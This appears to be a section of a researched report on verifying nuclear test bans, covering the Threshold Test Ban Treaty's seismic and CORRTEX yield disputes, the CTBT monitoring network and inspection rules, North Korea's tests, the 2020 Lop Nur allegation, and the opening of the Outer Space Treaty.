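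The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, to leave time for a companion treaty, and both countries were free to test large warheads until then. Some of the American prototypes had two to seven times the yield that the treaty would allow. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that these tests had provided the data for a new generation of missile warheads. He assumed that the Soviets had done the same, which would make slightly exceeding the limit later less valuable to either side.

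The companion Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, covers nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Soviet Union used these to dig canals and to create underground stores for oil and gas. Because either country could have passed off a weapon test as a civil project, the treaty sets the same limit of 150 kilotons for each explosion. A group of charges fired together may total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeds 150, the other party must be able to identify each explosion and determine its yield. For these large groups, the treaty allowed foreign observers to measure the yield on site, years before either country accepted this for weapon tests.

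### Calibration data and accidental breaches

The 1974 treaty confined weapon tests to declared sites. Its protocol required each country to describe the geology of those sites and to give the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. The other country could then compare these figures with its own seismic records to calibrate its yield estimates.

Weapons designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be. In a separate understanding, which became known as the "whoops" clause, the two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

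The data exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off for 16 years. President Carter withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead, and President Reagan wanted stronger verification first. Both countries said they were observing the limit anyway, but they exchanged no calibration data until June 1988.

Ratification was delayed partly because some senators did not trust the yield estimates, even though ratification would have brought the data to improve them. However, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, notes that the treaty provided no independent check on the yields that each side supplied. Many experts therefore doubted the value of the data.

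### From ground motion to kilotons

Analysts usually began with P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive from an explosion, which compress and stretch the rock much as sound does air. At each station they calculated a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the wave's greatest height in its first few seconds, T is the time one cycle takes, and C corrects for distance. Analysts averaged the magnitudes from many stations and converted the result into a yield, using a formula based on explosions of known size. Because the Soviet Union had announced few of its yields, the Americans based their formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

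This caused a systematic error, or bias. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. The United States had early evidence of the problem. In 1965 it fired an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

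Seismologists have since published separate formulas for the two sites, with the yield Y in kilotons and logarithms to base ten:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a lawful test appears to be three times the limit.

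The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from every Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on the amount, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale:

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | about 150 kilotons |

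The US government's own formula was secret, so these figures illustrate the effect and do not reproduce official estimates.

### The correction Washington chose

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. According to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), the panel recommended 0.2 magnitude units, although the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40. It chose the smaller correction because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

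A low correction reduces the risk of missing a violation but increases the risk of finding one that never happened. Military planners might reasonably accept that trade when they estimate the power of an opponent's weapons, but it is much harder to defend as the basis for an accusation. The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The government raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but kept the accusation until 1990. That year, the Bush administration's first compliance report dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

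Surface waves provided a check on the correction because they travel along the top of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 brought the two methods into agreement for Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk.

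Even with the larger correction, a handful of big explosions at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh accepted that these tests might have somewhat exceeded the limit, but thought that the local rock or a slightly inaccurate formula could also explain the result. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues also rejected the official correction, and calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk.

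The whole series of tests was more informative than any single test. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will make about half of its tests appear slightly too large. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared too large. Statistical studies, including work at Livermore, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

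The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger in the late 1970s, which looked suspicious. The Soviets may have first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it, or they may simply have moved their largest permitted tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

### A cable in the path of the shock wave

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a different method, CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), which measures the shock wave close to the explosion. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device, and lower an electrical cable to below the device's depth. When the device explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much of it is still intact. Analysts use the shrinking length to calculate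 how far the shock wave has travelled.

A more powerful explosion drives the shock wave outward faster. For a few thousandths of a second, the distance depends mainly on the yield and relatively little on the type of rock, at least in the rocks where the United States had experience. American analysts used an empirical formula that simplifies to:

R = 6.29 × Y^0.175 × t^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 100-kiloton explosion has travelled about 14.1 metres, and that from a 150-kiloton explosion about 15.1 metres. A one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the device can therefore change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so workers have to survey the holes very carefully.

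Scientists express the accuracy of a method as an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment gave these figures for large explosions:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range around an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves, as US officials described the method | 2 | 75–300 |
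| Several kinds of seismic wave, uncalibrated Soviet site | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 at the wider factor |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, calibrated site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, in familiar rock | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Chemical analysis of the nuclear debris | 1.1 | 136–165 |

Combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty because their random errors partly cancel. Three independent measurements, each uncertain by a factor of 2, give a combined estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. Calibration removes most of the remaining bias. Chemical analysis of the debris is the most precise method, but it can reveal how a weapon works, so neither country was likely to allow it.

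CORRTEX also needed a kind of calibration, because analysts had to know which part of the record to trust. Van der Vink and Paine describe a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite for which the average over a 4.5-millisecond stretch of data gave 110 kilotons. A narrower stretch, chosen from experience with that rock, gave 60 kilotons.

The method was intrusive too. Foreign specialists would spend about ten weeks at the test site before each explosion. They had to examine the outside of the canister holding the device, and their cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that carried information about the device's design. American engineers built equipment that avoided recording this information, and the US government decided it could accept Soviet visitors in Nevada. Large or oddly shaped canisters could also distort the shock wave, so the testing country had to accept limits on how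 it arranged its experiment.

CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because someone must install its cable in advance. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, by the physicist Frederick Lamb (1988), concludes that such methods could monitor the 150-kiloton limit but are irrelevant to a complete ban.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two countries tried the rival methods together. Each agreed to set off an explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site. Specialists from both sides measured the shock wave at the site, and seismic stations recorded each explosion from a distance. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

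According to press reports, CORRTEX cables in two holes measured the Nevada explosion at 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS ran a headline about an American "violation", and US officials replied that the yield was clearly below the limit. The readings are consistent, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and could easily give 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion. But American officials were now arguing that an estimate above 150 kilotons did not prove a violation, which they had been slow to accept for Soviet tests.

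Seismologists outside the government estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, close to the on-site result that reached the press. The US government refused to release the official figure, although Soviet officials had said they were willing to publish it.

Other evidence came from a Soviet journal, which in 1989 published the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of them well enough for a comparison, and all four seismic estimates fell within 30 per cent of the published yields. The sample is small and the comparison relies on Soviet figures, but the results fit the claim that calibrated seismology could match CORRTEX.

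### The dispute over uncertainty

The Reagan administration argued that distant seismic stations could not provide the accuracy that "effective verification" required. With an uncertainty factor of 2, a Soviet test of 300 kilotons might pass as lawful. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that this mattered more than it had in 1974, because most Soviet long-range missile warheads now had yields of around 500 kilotons, so tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would be close enough to be useful. They also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet test sites.

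One critic, Lamb, responded by calculating that a 300-kiloton explosion had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. The chance that two such explosions would both appear to comply was one in 1,600. A country planning a series of illegal tests would therefore run a greater risk with each one. It also could not control whether the error made a test look smaller or larger, and a 300-kiloton explosion was as likely to appear to be 600 kilotons or more as 150 or less.

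Multiplying the odds in this way works only if the errors are random. An error in the geological correction affects every test in the same direction. If the Americans subtracted too much, all Soviet tests would look smaller than they were, and repeated cheating would not become riskier. This was the best technical argument for going to the test site. Inspectors did not have to measure every large explosion, however, because one or two independently measured explosions in each geological area would remove most of the bias. The Office of Technology Assessment reached this conclusion and suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration. Seismology could then be used for routine monitoring without foreigners at every test.

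Van der Vink and Paine make the more serious charge that officials misused the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They cite June 1988 testimony by the director of the US arms control agency. When Congress asked why he believed that the Soviets were probably cheating, he replied that the United States could not verify their compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of cheating.

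The US government also turned down chances to collect better data. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted, but by then the United States had tightened its export controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and would not supply the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 stations inside the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even though the Soviets seemed willing. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already installed three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

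Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, so their article and that study do not independently support each other. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the government for test data. But some of their evidence comes from opponents of a test ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues", because the more time negotiators spent on a method that was useless for a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one.

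Gaffney's account shows that some officials had a political reason to prefer CORRTEX, but their technical complaint was valid. American seismic estimates in the early 1980s were too imprecise to distinguish a 150-kiloton test from a 200-kiloton one with confidence. The evidence did not, however, support the claims that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty or that only CORRTEX at every large test could solve the problem.

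### The 1990 protocol

The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September, and they entered into force on 11 December. The protocol uses both of the rival methods, and the size of the planned explosion determines which rights apply. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* summarises the triggers:

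| Planned yield | What the other country may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Send inspectors to the test site |
| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the shock wave on site and use seismic monitoring |

Inspectors could examine the rock around the explosion, which affects both kinds of yield estimate. The protocol designated stations inside the testing country for the seismic measurements.

These rights are of little use without warning, so the protocol requires each country to announce every year the tests it plans for the next calendar year. At least 200 days before any test that gives the other country verification rights, the testing country must provide details such as the planned date and place. The other country then has 20 days to say what it intends to do. The notice period is long because the practical work takes time, with eight to ten weeks needed just to drill a hole for a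 nuclear device.

The triggers depend on the yield that the testing country declares in advance. A government could announce a test of 34 kilotons to keep inspectors away and then set off something larger, but to break the 150-kiloton limit it would have to exceed its announced yield more than fourfold. Even a distant seismic network with an uncertainty factor of 2 would probably detect that. Seismic monitoring, which is cheaper and less intrusive than on-site inspection, therefore protects the inspection system against false declarations, and inspectors do not have to attend every small test.

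The United States could never use its new rights at a declared Soviet test, because the last one took place at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

More recent accusations concern explosions far below the treaty's limit. The U.S. State Department (2025) repeated earlier assessments that since 1996 Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, without the notification the treaty requires. Its public report gives no technical evidence and describes no new developments in 2024. The department argues that without accurate annual notifications the United States could not exercise its verification rights.

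## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: a global sensor network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests of up to 150 kilotons that earlier treaties had allowed the superpowers. Governments negotiated it from 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. India withheld its consent in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this ending unusual. President Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

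Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, which gives each of them a veto. These countries took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted such a list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to start or continue.

The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. It did so to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, according to SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin research institute that advises the German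 government. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer.

The treaty's verification system must be ready when the treaty enters into force, so the signatories set up a preparatory body in Vienna, usually called the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), to build it in advance. Most of the sensors now work, but the procedures for questioning and inspecting a state suspected of testing do not yet apply.

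### Twenty years of trials

Scientists had worked out much of the monitoring network before diplomats began drafting the treaty. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts to find out how countries could pool their earthquake records. The group kept meeting through long periods when nobody was negotiating a test ban. A document list of the Conference on Disarmament includes a report, dated March 1995, on the group's fortieth session.

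The group ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations in 37 countries measured the arrival times and strengths of seismic signals and sent the measurements over the telecommunications network that weather services use. The measurements were quick to send, but scientists in other countries could not check them against the original recordings. In the second trial, in 1991, the participants exchanged the recordings themselves, and four experimental data centres processed them in parallel.

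The third trial began in January 1995, while the treaty was under negotiation. It used a single data centre near Washington, which received a continuous feed from a core group of stations and requested recordings from others as needed. The treaty adopted this design. The negotiators could draw on a working prototype, whereas the experts of 1958 had records from only one underground nuclear explosion.

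### The sensors

The International Monitoring System uses four technologies. The complete network will have 337 facilities:

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
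| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound travels far through seawater. The primary seismic stations transmit data continuously, and the auxiliary ones supply recordings on request. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating, according to CTBTO (2026).

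Each country owns and operates the stations on its territory, under the authority of the Organization's staff. Western experts rejected such an arrangement in 1958 because a host could falsify its records. The treaty partly addresses this risk by requiring procedures to authenticate the data (CTBTO, 2023). A host would also have trouble falsifying other countries' recordings of the same event.

Stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Its computers produce lists of events within hours, and analysts then correct them. Every member can get the raw recordings as well as the finished bulletins, so a country without its own sensors can hire a seismologist to check the results. The treaty leaves it to governments, rather than the Centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

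Funding is a weakness of the monitoring system. SWP noted in August 2026 that the United States had not yet paid its contributions for the year. The same month, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring work.

### From signals to an identified event

Analysts must group the signals that come from the same event before they can calculate its location and depth or identify it. Richards and Zavales point out that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those of RAINIER, the 1.7-kiloton American test of 1957. Stations around the world therefore record many overlapping signals from different sources.

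In most cases, analysts can then tell an earthquake from an explosion by its depth, its location and the surface-wave comparison from the 1960s. The comparison works poorly for very small events because their surface waves disappear in the background noise. For these, analysts compare P waves with S waves, which shake the rock from side to side, at stations within about a thousand kilometres. An explosion usually produces weaker S waves, relative to its P waves, than an earthquake does.

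Telling a nuclear explosion from a chemical one requires radioactive evidence, which none of these methods provide. Xenon is the most useful element for this because it is a gas that barely reacts with rock and can seep out through cracks. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that the network could detect xenon from at least half of all tests of about one kiloton or more, even if experienced testers had tried to contain them. The estimate excludes tests well below one kiloton, which produce less xenon.

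Mining companies also set off large chemical explosions. To reduce false alarms, the treaty provides for members to voluntarily report any single blast that uses 300 tonnes of explosive or more.

The CTBTO puts the network's current detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. The members could change the number of stations through a fairly simple administrative procedure, but adding a new technology, such as satellites, would require a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can block.

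### How an inspection would work

If the treaty enters into force, a government that suspects another of a test should first try to clear the matter up "whenever possible", but it may request an inspection without doing so. If it asks the other government directly, the answer is due within 48 hours. It may also ask through the Executive Council, which has 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 to return the answer. With the 48 hours allowed for the answer itself, this route can take four days, so a government that fears the evidence will fade might not use it.

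A request for an inspection must cite data from the network or technical information that a state has lawfully collected with its own sensors. A spy's report would not be enough. The Director-General, who heads the Organization's staff, checks the request and asks the suspected country for an explanation, and the following deadlines apply:

| Time since the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
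| 6 hours | The suspected country receives it |
| 24 hours | All other members receive it |
| About 3 days | The suspected country's explanation is due, 72 hours after the Director-General asks for it |
| 96 hours | The Executive Council decides |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |

Inspectors need to arrive quickly because the small aftershocks in the rock around an explosion die away, and the main xenon isotope loses half its radioactivity every five days. If the Council takes its full 96 hours, the team has two days left to travel. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires members to issue visas to inspectors within 48 hours and to choose points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within a day.

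An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Council members vote for it. The two countries in the dispute may join the discussion but not the vote. Because only votes in favour count, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the inspection. It is therefore easier to win approval to inspect a country with few allies and trading partners than one with many.

An inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the Council approving the inspection, which then continues unless 26 members vote to end it. The team needs 26 votes to drill for samples or to stay beyond the normal limit of 60 days, up to a maximum of 130.

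The inspection area must be a single piece of land or sea of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods, such as looking for disturbed ground and recording aftershocks.

The host can protect secrets unrelated to the inspection under rules called managed access. It may cover equipment, limit what inspectors measure, and close off sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. That total is 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area, and a closed site could easily contain a tunnel entrance. The host must therefore make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation there, and the inspectors' report must describe how much access they received.

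The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether a state broke the treaty. The members can then suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the United Nations. The Council can also penalise a frivolous or abusive request, for example by charging the requesting state for the preparations or suspending its right to ask for another inspection.

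None of this can happen before the treaty enters into force. There is no Executive Council to vote, and the treaty does not yet oblige any government to answer a question within 48 hours or to admit inspectors. The Organization's staff rehearsed the procedure in large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but both countries had invited them.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country to have announced nuclear tests since India and Pakistan did so in 1998. Its six explosions, all in tunnels at the same site, were the network's first real trials. The magnitudes below are the network's, and the US Geological Survey's are slightly higher.

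| Date | Magnitude | What the network recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 seismic stations; xenon in northern Canada two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 seismic stations; no radioactive trace |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 seismic and 2 infrasound stations; xenon in Japan 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | Seismic signals; no conclusive radioactive trace |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Seismic signals; no conclusive radioactive trace |
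| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | More than 100 stations; a second event of magnitude 4.1 about eight minutes later, probably a collapse underground |

The first test was the hardest to detect. It released less than a kiloton, and the network was little more than half built, yet seismic stations as far away as South America recorded it. The xenon reached a station at Yellowknife, in Canada, and computer models of the wind traced it back to North Korea.

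In 2013 the gas escaped much later, perhaps when workers opened the tunnel. The Japanese station at Takasaki detected two forms of xenon that decay at different rates, and their ratio was consistent with an explosion on the day of the test. But the network obtained clear radioactive evidence from only two of the six tests. The 2009 explosion was larger than the first and apparently leaked nothing that the stations could detect.

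These successes came under favourable conditions. North Korea announced each test and made no serious effort to muffle the signals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of the monitoring system. That is reassuring for explosions of a kiloton or more, but it is weaker evidence about very small ones, because a test that nobody detects is not counted as a failure. India said it had set off two explosions of under a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but no seismic station outside the country is known to have recorded them. Either the network of the time missed them or they were much smaller than India announced.

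### The two signals of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after the New START treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation. Since 2019 the State Department had only voiced concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in the north-west. According to KION, DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling them in underground cavities.

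Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the explosion had occurred at 09:18 GMT, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then confirmed in a second statement that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events" at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne threshold and that the data alone did not allow a confident judgment about their cause.

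Floyd's two statements are compatible because the network had recorded something, but analysts could not identify it as a nuclear explosion. Much of the press attention went to a station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as part of the international network. The Americans were thus relying partly on data that other governments could also examine.

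Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes. According to Newsday, he added that the signals pointed to a single charge, unlike typical mining explosions. Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, so this is a reasonable argument against a mining blast, but it does not distinguish a nuclear device from one large chemical charge.

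SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tonnes for the yield, assuming no cavity. The formula seismologists use for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, which is reasonably close given that they derived it from far larger explosions in different rock. SWP assumes that a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, which would raise the yield to between 200 and 400 tonnes. It argues that an explosion of that size would be too powerful for a permitted experiment and was therefore probably nuclear.

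The argument depends on there having been a cavity, and the main public evidence for one is the second signal, which SWP interprets as the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If they were exact, the second event could not have been a collapse at the site of the first. Locations for such faint events can be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the distance does not refute SWP's reading, but it leaves the case for a cavity weak. Without a cavity, the estimate drops to about 10 tonnes, which a chemical explosion could easily produce. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously.

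Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They cautioned that a test could have occurred elsewhere on the large site, or in those tunnels without visible signs. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim. The United States may have better evidence that it has not published.

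China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and "merely a pretext" for the United States to resume its own testing, as quoted in the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Beijing has not offered an alternative explanation for the signals. Yeaw said that in earlier talks China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Such stations would help a country that had done nothing wrong, but they would also reveal more about its lawful experiments.

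With the treaty in force, the United States could have demanded an explanation within days and requested an inspection in the summer of 2020. The request might have failed, because the United States would have had to persuade 30 governments with a signal that the Organization's own staff could not identify. The published locations are also too far apart to fit into one inspection area, which can be at most 50 kilometres across, and no country has to accept two inspections at once. The United States would therefore have needed better coordinates from its own sensors. But if inspectors had reached the right place within six days, they could have looked for aftershocks and fresh xenon, which have long since disappeared.

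The dispute instead became public more than five years after the event. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the INF Treaty that governments should raise such doubts early and, where possible, in confidence, because public accusations tend to harden into fixed positions.

### Tests too small to see

The treaty text bans "any other nuclear explosion" but does not define one. Under the American reading, known as the zero-yield standard, a country may compress plutonium with chemical explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. The United States has carried out 34 of these "subcritical" experiments in Nevada since 1992. According to SWP, the nuclear energy they release is roughly equivalent to 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

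The network's threshold of 500 tonnes is about five trillion times larger. Between those two yields, distant sensors cannot reliably show whether a country has kept to the zero-yield standard. An inspector at the site might struggle too, since Rodgers and Bermudez describe the boundary between a subcritical experiment and a self-sustaining reaction as technically hard to draw, and governments left it undefined in 1996.

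How much this matters depends on what a country can learn from tiny tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest four explanations for a possible small Chinese test. China may have wanted to check that a warhead would not go off in an accident, to improve its designs, or to learn what a muffled test looks like so that it could detect one elsewhere. It may also have made a mistake, as the United States did in 1957, when a safety experiment called Coulomb-C unexpectedly exploded with the force of 500 tonnes of TNT and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site. Under the 1974 treaty, the superpowers agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The comprehensive ban makes no such allowance, so a failed safety experiment would break it.

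China has more to gain from small nuclear tests than the older nuclear powers do. SWP counts 45 Chinese tests up to 1996, against 1,054 American ones, and thinks that data from small explosions could help China check its computer models and develop low-yield warheads. A few such tests could be quite useful to a country that already has several hundred warheads, though they would not by themselves give a country its first hydrogen bomb.

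Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if Washington insists on testing, the powers could allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. This would bring the law closer to what the sensors can detect. The monitoring would have to take place at the test site because, with SWP's decoupling factor of 20 to 40, an explosion that looked like 500 tonnes from a distance could be 10 to 20 kilotons if the tester dug a large enough cavity. A permitted threshold would also give up the simplicity of a complete ban, under which any proven nuclear explosion is a violation, whatever its size.

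The alternative is to improve the sensors. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and measured the ground motion, sound, electromagnetic signals and tracer gases. The aim, according to NNSA (2026), was to improve detection of decoupled explosions like the one it says China carried out.

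### Will anyone resume testing?

The United States last tested in 1992, and the law behind its moratorium lets it resume if another country tests, so the accusation against China matters beyond the treaty. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He gave the order to the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons. They found that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement.

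The United States had not resumed nuclear explosive testing by the autumn of 2026. SWP estimates that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years to prepare one with full instruments. The technical case for testing is weak. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Senator Jack Reed said that the heads of the weapons laboratories had certified for 25 consecutive years that they had no technical need for tests, according to CNDP's *US Senate warns of China’s nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*. Rodgers and Bermudez, like SWP, conclude that a general return to testing would help America's rivals more than the United States, which already has the most test data.

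Russia has kept its signature on the treaty, and President Putin has said it will test only if the United States does so first. After Trump's announcement, Putin told officials to draw up proposals on preparing for tests. The United States already accuses Russia of secret low-yield explosions, which Russia denies. China says it is keeping to its moratorium and has urged the United States to renew its own commitment.

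States could allow visits to their test sites without a treaty in force. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

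## The Outer Space Treaty: open doors on the Moon, no inspections in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty bans its members from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It entered into force on 10 October 1967 and has 118 parties, according to Secure World Foundation (2026), a space policy think tank. They include the United States, Russia and China. Unlike the comprehensive test ban, the treaty is in force, but it has no sensor network, inspectors or organisation to judge compliance. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon, though none exist yet, but they have no right to inspect the thousands of satellites in Earth orbit.

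### What Article IV bans and allows

Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty*, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, is stricter about the Moon than about orbit. It forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies, although military personnel may do scientific work there. In orbit it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

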